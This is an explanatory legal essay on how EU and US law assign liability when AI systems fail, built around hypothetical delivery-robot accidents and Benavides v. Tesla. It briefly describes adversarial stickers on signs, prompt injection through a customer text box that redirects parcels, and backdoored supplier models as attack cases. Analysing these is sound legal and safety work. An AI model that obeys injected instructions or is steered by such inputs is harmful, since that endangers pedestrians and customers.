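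The condition about safeguards is sound, and it gives the written threat model a practical use. A developer who planned for plausible attacks and tested the robot against people who knew its defences can answer a charge of carelessness well. Requiring the attacker's name is harder to justify as a test of fault, since a skilled attacker may leave no trace however careful the developer was. It makes more sense as a rule about who pays, because the victim can't collect compensation from an unknown person.

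The pedestrian should therefore be able to recover the full loss from the firms that put the robot on the street, even if an attacker caused the accident. If the attacker is ever found, the firms should be able to recover what they paid. The firms should divide the loss according to who could have stopped this attack. The developer should bear most of it if a second sensor would have kept the robot at the kerb, and the courier firm should bear most of it if customers had reported the doctored sign for a week and the firm kept sending robots past it.

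## How does European Union law divide responsibility?

European Union law deals separately with preventing harm and compensating for it. The 2024 AI Act gives developers and deployers duties before anything goes wrong, and authorities can fine those who neglect them. Compensation comes from product liability law, which is largely the same across the EU, and from each country's tort law, the general law on compensating people for wrongful harm. A developer can therefore owe the pedestrian €50,000 even if it complied with the AI Act, and a breach of the Act doesn't by itself entitle the pedestrian to anything.

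### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act requires robustness only of "high-risk" systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows two ways for a system to qualify as high-risk. Its use may appear on a list that includes filtering job applications, grading students and scoring borrowers. Or the system may be a product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body has to assess under EU safety laws, such as those on lifts and medical devices. The language model that reads the courier firm's delivery notes probably doesn't qualify either way, in which case Article 15 wouldn't require it to resist prompt injection.

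The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lives. Paragraph 4 covers unintended problems and requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings. Developers may use backups or fail-safe plans to do this. If a system keeps learning after release, its developer must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

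Snow may not count as an error, a fault or an inconsistency. Recital 75, one of the explanatory notes that precede the articles, helps a little. The version in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75* includes "unexpected situations" and suggests mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation. But recitals only guide the reading of the articles, and snow is predictable in a northern city. Article 10 fits better, because it requires training and test data to take account of the geographical setting where the system is meant to work. A developer who trains and tests a system only on clear streets and then sells it to a snowy city has not met that requirement.

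Paragraph 5 requires systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered ready-made models and adversarial examples, which the article describes as inputs designed to make a model err. That description is broad enough to include prompt injection, although the article doesn't name it. The word "unauthorised" may cause more difficulty. Nobody authorised the stickers on the sign, but a firm invites its customers to fill in a text box, so a customer who types an attack there has permission to use the box.

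If the stickers only advertise a band, nobody has attempted to alter the robot's behaviour, so paragraph 4 applies instead. It requires systems to be as resilient to accidents as possible, which sounds stricter than the requirement that measures against attacks be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks".

Developers can satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products. Recital 19 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms that a high-risk system meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the manufacturer's declaration covers them.

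### What developers and deployers must do

Most of the Act's duties fall on the developer. According to Osborne Clarke's text, the developer must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. The system must keep logs and, where appropriate, let a person stop it in a safe state. The instructions must give the accuracy the developer measured and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it. A developer who knows that snow hides road markings and doesn't mention it has therefore breached a specific duty. A breach is harder to show if the developer discloses the problem but still sells a robot that copes poorly with snow.

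After release, the developer must run a post-market monitoring system, collecting and reviewing experience from use to see when something needs correcting. A developer who has reason to think a system doesn't comply must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform the deployers. If ten courier firms each saw one robot enter a crossing wrongly, the developer would have to look for a pattern across the firms.

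The deployer must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system and ensure any input data it controls is relevant and representative. If it has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell both the developer or distributor and the authorities. It must report a serious incident immediately, first to the developer, even if it expects a lawsuit. Serious incidents include deaths and serious harm to health, though it is debatable whether a broken wrist is serious enough.

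Both parties must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is long enough to trace an injected instruction that takes effect after 60 days. Component suppliers must agree in writing with the developer on what information and technical access they will provide. Suppliers of some free and open-source components are exempt.

A deployer takes over the developer's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original assessment didn't foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. When a deployer takes over, the original developer is no longer the provider of that system but must still hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and give technical access. A developer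 is exempt from these duties if it clearly stated that nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one.

This seems fair, since whoever changes a model should be responsible for the change. But it may discourage a hospital from retraining a diagnostic model on its own patients' data, even though training on local data is one of the better-supported remedies for distribution shift. The developer can avoid much of this problem by planning for local training in the original assessment.

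The maximum fine for neglecting these duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a start-up with a turnover of €5 million faces at most €150,000. None of the fine goes towards the pedestrian's medical bills.

### What counts as "appropriate"?

Article 15 doesn't specify how robust a system must be. In *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide for engineers, the AAI Institute complains that the Act doesn't clearly define these terms. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also find shortcomings in Article 15 and try to connect its legal terms with those of machine learning research. Tamponi and colleagues make the related objection that nobody can define the relevant disturbances unambiguously.

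There is a case for leaving "appropriate" undefined, since no single error rate would suit a lift, a hiring tool and a tumour detector, and a fixed figure would soon be out of date. Article 8 ties compliance to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, so the standard can rise as methods improve. But Article 9 lets the developer choose the metrics and thresholds. One developer might require correct behaviour at 95% of snowy crossings and another at 99.9%, and both could call their choice appropriate.

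Harmonised standards should narrow that range. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and a developer who follows one is presumed to have met the legal requirements it covers. The standards are late, and the European Parliament and Council gave the delay as one reason for amending the AI Act in July 2026. They also wanted the Commission to request further standards, based on the AI Act ones, for firms that must comply with both the Act and product safety law. Those will probably take even longer. The international standards on neural network robustness are useful guidance in the meantime, but following them doesn't by itself create the presumption.

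### The postponed dates

The July amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for the listed uses and by a year for AI in products.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | Deadline for national laws on product liability; the new rules cover products that reach the market after this date |
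| 20 January 2027 | New Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act rules for high-risk AI in products, such as medical devices |

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A lender that buys a credit-scoring system in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without these duties applying to either the lender or the developer.

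### Why Article 15 doesn't apply directly to the robot

The delivery robot is probably a machine in the legal sense. Until the Omnibus changed the AI Act in July, the Act would have applied directly to high-risk AI in machines. The requirements will now go into the Machinery Regulation instead, according to an official memorandum on the Northern Ireland Assembly's website. That regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to another document on the site. Classifying the robot as a motor vehicle would make little difference, because the AI Act similarly leaves vehicles to their own safety laws.

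The Commission has to write the AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, detailed rules it adopts under powers from Parliament and the Council. According to the guide *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, those acts must carry over the technical requirements, including Article 15, and the developer's duties on quality management, logs, post-market monitoring and incident reports.

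It doesn't include Article 26, which contains the deployer's duties. Unless the Commission or a member state adds something similar, the robots' developer will have to monitor how they perform, but the courier firm will have no matching duty under these laws to monitor them, suspend them or report accidents. This is strange, because the robots' safety depends so much on when and where the courier firm runs them.

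According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, the effect of the move depends on what the delegated acts contain. Until those acts exist, machine makers may rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards to show that they meet the corresponding machinery requirements, but this option is of little use until the standards are published.

### The new Product Liability Directive

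The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and, like it, imposes strict liability. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* confirms that the directive (2024/2853) covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. A robot that the courier firm bought in 2025 stays under the old law even if it hurts somebody in 2029, unless someone has modified it so heavily that it counts as a new product.

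Member states have until the same date to write the directive into national law. Directives bind states, not private firms, so if a country misses the deadline, the pedestrian may have to rely on the old national rules in the meantime. States generally can't make the new rules stricter or more lenient, but they decide how to calculate compensation, whether it includes pain and suffering, and how convincing the evidence must be.

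Article 4 defines software as a product. Under Recital 13, this includes software in the cloud, and AI developers count as manufacturers. If a defective vision model made the robot unsafe, the pedestrian can claim the whole loss from either the robot's developer or the model's supplier. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. A developer who builds such software into a commercial robot is still liable for its defects, so the pedestrian can claim compensation without volunteers having to pay it.

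The directive's list of liable parties includes manufacturers of products and components and, when the manufacturer is outside the EU, importers and the manufacturer's representatives. Deployers aren't on the list, so the courier firm can be liable under the directive only if it becomes a manufacturer, for example by putting its name on the robot in a way that presents the firm as its maker. Whether a logo on the side does this could be disputed, because it may only tell people who operates the robot.

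The firm can also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying the robot, but Article 8 applies only if the firm then supplies the robot or puts it into service. The definition of "putting into service" covers the first use of a product not yet placed on the market, which doesn't obviously describe a robot already in the firm's fleet. Recital 40 resolves this by treating a product substantially modified through software as newly supplied or put into service when the change is made.

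### Defects that appear after sale

Article 7 of the directive requires a court deciding whether a product is defective to consider foreseeable use, safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements and any ability the product has to keep learning. Recital 32 adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The maker of Matthias's robot dog could therefore not avoid liability by arguing that nobody programmed it to gallop.

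Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. Article 11 removes this defence if the cause is software, an update, or the lack of an update necessary for safety, and this was within the manufacturer's control. Control lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, which may be the whole working life of a connected robot.

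Recital 51 discusses missing updates mainly as a cybersecurity problem, but the article refers to safety in general, so it could also apply to concept drift. If the city takes away the robots' right of way at certain crossings and the developer never updates the software, the developer can't defend itself by showing that the robot was safe when it was sold. The recital adds that the directive creates no duty to supply updates, and that a manufacturer isn't liable when the owner fails to install one. Supplying a better version, such as a winter update, doesn't by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

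### What the pedestrian has to prove

The pedestrian has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link, but has no access to the model, the training data or the logs. Under Article 9, once the pedestrian has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must be able to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.

Under Article 10, the court must presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary circumstances. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. The developer may rebut any of these presumptions.

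A further presumption is aimed at complex technology. If proof remains excessively difficult after disclosure, the pedestrian only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Recital 48 lists machine learning as a source of this difficulty and says the claimant needn't explain how the AI system's characteristics make the case hard to prove. A pedestrian might therefore succeed with the accident report, a weather record and evidence that robots of the same type had misjudged other snowy crossings.

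The delays to the AI Act weaken one of these presumptions. A breach of Article 15 would be a natural way to establish a defect, but the developer can't breach it until the corresponding rules apply to the robot. Even then, the pedestrian would have to show that the developer's level of robustness wasn't "appropriate", which will be hard without agreed standards. A missing logging function would be easier to prove, and recital 46 gives it as an example of a breach that leads to the presumption.

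The two laws also set very different time limits. An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and in most cases no more than ten years from when the product reached the market. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for a minimum of six months. A developer who lawfully deleted the logs before the claim arrived can't disclose them, and so wouldn't trigger the presumption that follows a refusal to disclose. The pedestrian's lawyer should therefore ask for the logs at once.

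### The state-of-knowledge defence and excluded losses

A developer isn't liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. Under Recital 52, the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the developer knew. Article 11 extends the relevant period beyond the product's release to the time it remains under the manufacturer's control, so a developer who can still send updates may have to keep up with new research.

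Adversarial examples are too well known for this defence to cover them in general. If the defect is that the robot will enter a crossing because of one misread sign, the developer shouldn't escape liability by arguing that nobody could have found the exact pattern on the sign. The defence is more plausible for a well-hidden backdoor in a supplier's model. Article 18 lets member states keep existing rules that deny the defence, or introduce new ones for particular kinds of product, so the result may depend on the country.

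The directive gives only natural persons a right to compensation, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It excludes property used only for work and the defective product itself. If the fall also broke a phone that the pedestrian used for both work and private calls, the developer would owe the price of the phone but not the cost of recovering work files from it.

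The directive doesn't allow claims for purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination. Someone wrongly refused a loan by a drifting model can't claim under it, and neither can a courier firm that loses business because its robots stop working. A customer whose parcel goes to a thief after a prompt injection can't claim either, because the directive covers property only if it is damaged or destroyed. All of them would have to rely on contract law, data protection law, discrimination law or national tort law.

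### Applying the laws to the snow accident

If the developer sold the robot for use in a snowy city, the public could reasonably expect it to stay off a crossing it can't recognise. The robot would probably be defective, and the developer could hardly claim that nobody could have discovered the problem with snow, because a winter of testing would have revealed it.

A manual that ruled out snow would help the developer's case but may not be enough. A court considers instructions among other circumstances under Article 7, but under recital 31, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. A courier firm with parcels to deliver may well send its robots out in snow. The developer would be much safer legally if it had built in an automatic weather lockout than if it relied on a warning in the manual.

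Where the AI Act applies directly to a system, a deployer that ignored such a warning would breach its duty to follow the instructions. The robot's courier firm may have no equivalent duty, for the reasons above. The pedestrian can still sue the firm under national tort law, which the directive leaves in place, but would often have to prove that the firm was careless. The directive's disclosure rules and presumptions don't apply to that claim.

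The courier firm's carelessness doesn't reduce what the developer owes the pedestrian, because under Article 13 a third party's contribution doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability. The pedestrian's own fault can reduce it. In the earlier example, where the courier firm bore 30% of the fault and the pedestrian 10%, the developer would owe the pedestrian €45,000. Whether the developer could then recover €15,000 from the courier firm depends on national law, because the directive's right of recourse covers only other parties on its list. If the developer couldn't recover that money and the pedestrian made no separate claim against the firm, the firm would again have little reason to keep its robots indoors.

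### Applying the laws to the stickers

The rule on third parties is even more important in the sticker version. Recital 55 gives the example of somebody who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability, but the article itself covers any third party. If the robot is defective, the developer owes full compensation even if the police never find the person with the stickers. National law decides whether the developer can recover the money from that person.

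The developer's best argument is therefore that the robot wasn't defective. Not every successful attack reveals a defect, since recital 55 refers to a vulnerability that makes the product less safe than the public is entitled to expect. People probably expect a robot to cope with a few stickers, which are common on city signs, but they may not expect it to withstand a projector that casts false signs onto several walls at once. The developer's threat model and adaptive tests would be useful evidence, though less so than in a negligence case, because the court is judging the robot's safety and not the developer's care.

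Once machinery law contains an equivalent of Article 15(5), the developer would have to take appropriate measures against adversarial examples. If the developer had taken none, the pedestrian could rely on the presumption of a defect. If the developer had hardened the model and added a second sensor, the dispute would again be about which measures are appropriate.

If the cause was a backdoor in the supplier's model, the developer and the supplier would be jointly and severally liable. Article 12 allows a robot maker to waive by contract its right to recover the cost from a small supplier, so the developer might be unable to pass the cost on. No contract can limit what either owes the pedestrian.

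### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims under national law easier to bring. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. This would have helped a pedestrian who sued a careless deployer. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

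The question returned to the European Parliament on 22 October 2026 and split the centrist parties that support the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the law back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger, saying that people hold the manufacturer liable if one explodes at home. She wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI.

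Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the Omnibus, answered that the EU already has a full set of rules in the AI Act, parts of which don't yet apply. The centre-right argued that Europe needs less regulation. Stanciuc also reports that some people in the industry support some form of liability. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested a framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

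Neither comparison describes the law well. The AI Act doesn't compensate anyone, so it can't replace liability rules. But the new Product Liability Directive already treats AI much like the exploding charger when it injures someone or damages their property. The disagreement is about cases outside that directive, such as carelessness by deployers, financial losses and discrimination. Supporters of a new law can point out that victims in these cases must rely on national rules that differ between countries. Opponents can reasonably reply that the EU should see how the new directive works before adding to it, and no court has yet had the chance to apply it to a robot.

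## How does United States law divide responsibility?

State tort law governs most compensation for injuries in the United States, and Congress has passed no general statute on liability for AI. The injured pedestrian could sue the robot's developer for negligence, defective design and failure to warn, usually in one lawsuit. The courier firm neither made nor sold the robot, so the claim against it would normally be for negligence, including any carelessness by the attendant it employs.

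Many states impose strict liability for defective products, and a robot is clearly a product. It is less clear whether strict liability covers a model offered as an online service. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo predicts that courts won't hold AI makers strictly liable if the courts regard AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to show that the maker was careless in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

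### Negligence and the missing standard

To decide whether a defendant took reasonable care, Judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would be expected to prevent. If a precaution costs $B$ and lowers the probability of a loss $L$ from $p_0$ to $p_1$, skipping it is careless when

$$B < (p_0 - p_1)\,L$$

In the earlier example with two firms, the developer could spend €10 on winter testing to cut the chance of a €1,000 accident from 5% to 1%. The testing would reduce the expected loss by €40, so a developer who skipped it would be negligent.

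Courts rarely have such numbers, so they often look at what other careful firms do. Siva Kumar and colleagues argued in 2018 that this wouldn't work for adversarial attacks. They imagined a consumer photography drone that injures someone after adversarial examples cause its image recognition to fail. Its maker might have used the best model available, but even the best models had this weakness. No industry had an established practice for preventing such failures, so a court would have nothing to compare the maker's conduct with.

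Published standards now fill part of that gap. A claimant can point to the NIST taxonomy or the ISO series and ask why the developer never wrote a threat model or tested the robot against attackers who knew its defences. But these documents don't set an acceptable failure rate, and NIST disclaims any legal effect for its taxonomy. They are more useful for showing that a developer skipped a step than for showing that the finished robot was too dangerous.

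Following common practice isn't a complete defence either. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, tugs lost their barges in a storm that radio weather reports had predicted. Few tugs carried radios for this purpose, but Hand's court still held the owner liable, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A developer whose robot had no weather lockout couldn't rely entirely on its rivals' robots having none.

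After a distribution shift, the claimant has to show that a careful developer would have anticipated the change and done something about it. This is easy to show when the change is snow, but hard when it is an unusual combination of lights. The claimant may not always need to explain what happened inside the model. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from the circumstances alone.

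That inference is weaker after an attack, because the attacker's conduct could also explain the misreading. The claimant would have to show that a careful developer would have planned for this type of attack and that the missing precaution would probably have stopped it.

### Design defects and safer alternatives

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a ruling in *Benavides v. Tesla*, describes two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product isn't reasonably safe without it. In Florida the claimant also needs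 an expert to prove the defect, and must show that the defect was probably a substantial factor in causing the injury.

For the snow accident, an automatic weather lockout is a good candidate for the safer alternative. It uses existing technology, costs little and would have kept the robot indoors.

Choosing an alternative design is harder in the sticker case. Adversarial training mainly protects against faint changes, so the claimant might be unable to prove that it would have prevented this accident. The developer could also argue that the resulting loss of accuracy would have injured other people. A robot that checks a map before it enters a crossing is a more convincing alternative, because a doctored sign can't change the map.

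Concept drift fits this claim poorly because Florida law requires the defect to have existed when the product left the manufacturer. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, also quotes a state statute that judges a design by the knowledge available at the time of manufacture. If a city takes away the robots' right of way two years after the sale, the claimant could argue that a robot without a means of learning new rules was defective from the start. Otherwise, the claimant would have to prove negligence in monitoring or updating the robot. Under the new EU directive, the developer remains responsible for as long as it can update the software.

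### Failure to warn

Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* gives an example of a failure-to-warn claim involving distribution shift. In the example, a company sells software that finds abnormalities in MRI scans but is unreliable on low-resolution images, and it doesn't tell buyers what resolution the software needs. A patient whose low-resolution scan leads to a misdiagnosis could sue for negligence and failure to warn.

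Manufacturers don't have to warn of obvious dangers, so the robot's developer might argue that everyone knows snow hides road markings. The Florida court rejected Tesla's similar argument that every driver knows the danger of not watching the road. Judge Beth Bloom held that the relevant danger was relying on Tesla's driver-assistance system to avoid a collision, and that reasonable people could disagree about whether that was obvious. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself. For the robot, the corresponding question is whether a courier firm would realise that it may drive onto a crossing it can't recognise.

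The claimant must also show that a better warning would have changed what happened. A Florida court would normally reject a claim about the manual's wording if the firm never read the manual, unless a flaw in the warning had kept the firm from reading it.

Warnings about attacks are often less useful. An attendant who has read that altered signs can fool the robot still cannot tell a dangerous sticker from an advertisement. A warning about prompt injection can be more useful, because a courier firm can respond by denying the model permission to change addresses.

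### When does a crime break the chain of causation?

Another person's carelessness rarely frees a manufacturer from liability, because an injury can have several legal causes, but a deliberate crime is more likely to. The traditional rule comes from the *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of the law that many American courts follow. Under that rule, a third party's crime frees the defendant from liability unless the defendant should have realised that it was creating an opportunity for such a crime and that somebody would probably take it. The defendant also can't escape liability by blaming the criminal if the risk of the crime was what made its conduct careless, as when a company makes a faulty lock and a burglar gets through it.

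A company that can foresee a crime doesn't necessarily have to make it impossible. In *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), a federal court in New York ruled for the maker of Tylenol after a woman died from taking capsules that an unknown person had laced with cyanide. The maker had used several tamper-resistant features, and the court accepted that no package could be completely tamper-proof.

Brookings takes a similar approach to AI. It accepts that sabotage might excuse a company, but not automatically, because companies are responsible for making their algorithms resilient to attacks they can reasonably foresee.

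Whether a crime was foreseeable depends largely on how specifically a court describes it. Hardly anyone could have foreseen these exact stickers on this sign. But by 2017 researchers had used stickers to make a classifier misread a stop sign, so the developer could have foreseen that somebody might alter a sign. A backdoor in a supplier's model would be harder to foresee, at least if the developer had checked the supplier carefully.

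If a developer's written threat model lists stickers and the developer did nothing about them, a claimant can use the document to prove that the developer foresaw the risk. Omitting stickers would help the developer little, because the claimant could prove the same point from published research.

### The attacker and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing or damaging a computer without authorisation, and exceeding authorised access. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and victims can sue. Siva Kumar and colleagues found that the Act fits some attacks on machine learning much better than others.

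Someone who intercepts and alters a model while a developer is downloading it almost certainly breaks this law. Poisoning a healthcare dataset plausibly does too, because a prosecutor could argue that the poisoned examples are code that damaged the model. The argument is weaker when a system is meant to learn from the public, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay was, because it is hard to say when ordinary inputs become malicious or when such a system counts as damaged.

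A prosecutor could argue that stickers on an altered road sign transmit code to the car, which is a computer, and damage it. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act supports this argument a little, because it covers the transmission of "information" as well as code. But the car's camera collects the image itself, and the software is unchanged once somebody removes the stickers. A court could reasonably decide that the attacker damaged a sign and endangered the public but didn't damage a computer.

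Siva Kumar and colleagues suggested that terms of service could help, since some courts had treated a breach of them as exceeding authorised access. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which held that people don't exceed their access merely by misusing information they are entitled to obtain. A customer who types a prompt injection into the delivery-notes box has permission to use the box, so it is uncertain whether they have exceeded authorised access. If the customer steals parcels this way, wire fraud may be easier to prove.

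The pedestrian can sue the person who doctored the sign without relying on this statute, because ordinary tort law covers deliberate injury. The practical obstacles are finding that person and collecting damages.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The first federal jury verdict on a fatal accident involving Tesla's Autopilot concerned a crash in Key Largo, Florida. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S along a rural two-lane road with Autopilot on. Autopilot steered and controlled the speed, but the driver was supposed to supervise it. It kept to 45 miles per hour on such roads, but McGee was pressing the accelerator to go 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and struck a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which hit two people beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured Dillon Angulo.

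Tesla stated in its manual that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, was only for highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have used geofencing, which disables a feature outside approved locations. General Motors already did this with its rival system, Super Cruise, and in 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

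The plaintiffs also criticised how Tesla checked whether drivers were paying attention. In the three months McGee had owned the car, it had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that a driver could end such a lockout by shifting into park and then back into drive.

Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, who admitted that watching the road was his job and that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. Tesla also relied on guidance from the Society of Automotive Engineers, which let the driver decide when to use driver-assistance features. In June 2025 Judge Bloom sent the case to a jury because McGee's fault didn't rule out a defect in Autopilot as another cause.

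Bloom also limited the tests that Tesla could show the jury. Its expert had driven cars from three other makers towards a target to show that no car of that year could have avoided the crash. She excluded the daytime runs, in which the cars approached the rear of a target in their own lane at 25 miles per hour, because they differed too much from the accident. She allowed the night-time runs towards the side of a target. A developer who offered tests on dry streets to show how its robot would behave in snow could face the same objection.

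In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the compensatory damages came to about $129 million, of which Tesla owed roughly $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

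Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that Benavides and Angulo were bystanders. If McGee had sued instead, the same percentages of fault would have left him with nothing in most states.

In October 2025 Bloom sanctioned Tesla for wilful violations, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs didn't exist. In February 2026 she refused to overturn the verdict, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal.

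*Benavides* is only partly a case about distribution shift. Tesla let drivers use Autopilot outside its operating conditions, much as a robot developer might let its robots run in snow when the manual rules it out. But the court's order records that the car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian. The car didn't brake or sound an alarm. The order doesn't show that unfamiliar surroundings made the model misread the scene. The verdict therefore supports liability for failing to enforce operating conditions, but doesn't show how a jury would treat a model that failed to recognise what was in front of it.

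### The appeal

Tesla has appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. Tesla argued after the trial that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers", and that McGee alone was to blame.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce adds that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It argues in its brief that geofencing, camera-based driver monitoring and automatic braking for objects outside the lane weren't standard at the time, so consumers wouldn't have expected them. Braking for such objects could also make a car stop for hazards that don't exist, and the car behind might hit it. The Chamber warns that large verdicts will discourage companies from offering new safety features.

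The objection about false braking, though reasonable, doesn't apply to geofencing. The plaintiffs can argue that Super Cruise proved geofencing was feasible, even if it wasn't yet common. They also argue that Tesla's marketing encouraged drivers to rely on Autopilot, which made McGee's carelessness foreseeable. Causation is the weakest part of their case, since their own experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot.

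The marketing argument is also weaker for McGee than for drivers in general. The court's order records no evidence that he had seen the Tesla commercial that described the car as driving itself, or heard Elon Musk's claims. He didn't think Musk's statements had affected his decision to buy the car. But he had probably watched online videos about the car's features, including one of people using it hands-free.

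The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that promotes free enterprise, challenges only the punitive damages. It argues that they are unavailable when a manufacturer followed industry standards, took steps to reduce the risk, or was less to blame than someone else. It also relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over Autopilot on what the foundation considers similar facts.

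The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. If the limit is based only on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, it would be about $128 million, which would reduce Tesla's total bill to about $170 million. But three times the full $129 million is more than the punitive damages the jury awarded, so a limit based on that figure would not reduce the bill.

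Most similar cases never reach a jury. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that Tesla settled, on confidential terms, a suit over a 2023 crash in which a car on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine, killing the car's driver. Such settlements may compensate families sooner, but they leave other courts with few rulings to follow.

### State and federal statutes

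A Colorado statute divides fault between developers and deployers, but only for certain discrimination claims. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and its main duties begin on 1 January 2027. It covers systems that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. Developers must tell deployers about intended uses, known limitations and material updates. Developers and deployers must both keep records for at least three years.

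Under the act, courts divide responsibility by relative fault when somebody brings a claim under existing discrimination law. The act doesn't create a new right to sue. Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* explains that the developer isn't liable if the deployer put the system to an unintended use, and that the act doesn't expand joint and several liability.

Suppose an employer uses a hiring tool built for office jobs to select warehouse workers, and the tool unlawfully disadvantages older applicants. If the developer's documents limited the tool to office jobs, only the employer would be liable. This gives developers a reason to state their tools' operating conditions, but also to state them very narrowly.

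The act replaces a broader Colorado law from 2024. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that President Trump's December 2025 executive order criticised the earlier law as excessive, and that the Justice Department joined a large AI developer's lawsuit against it.

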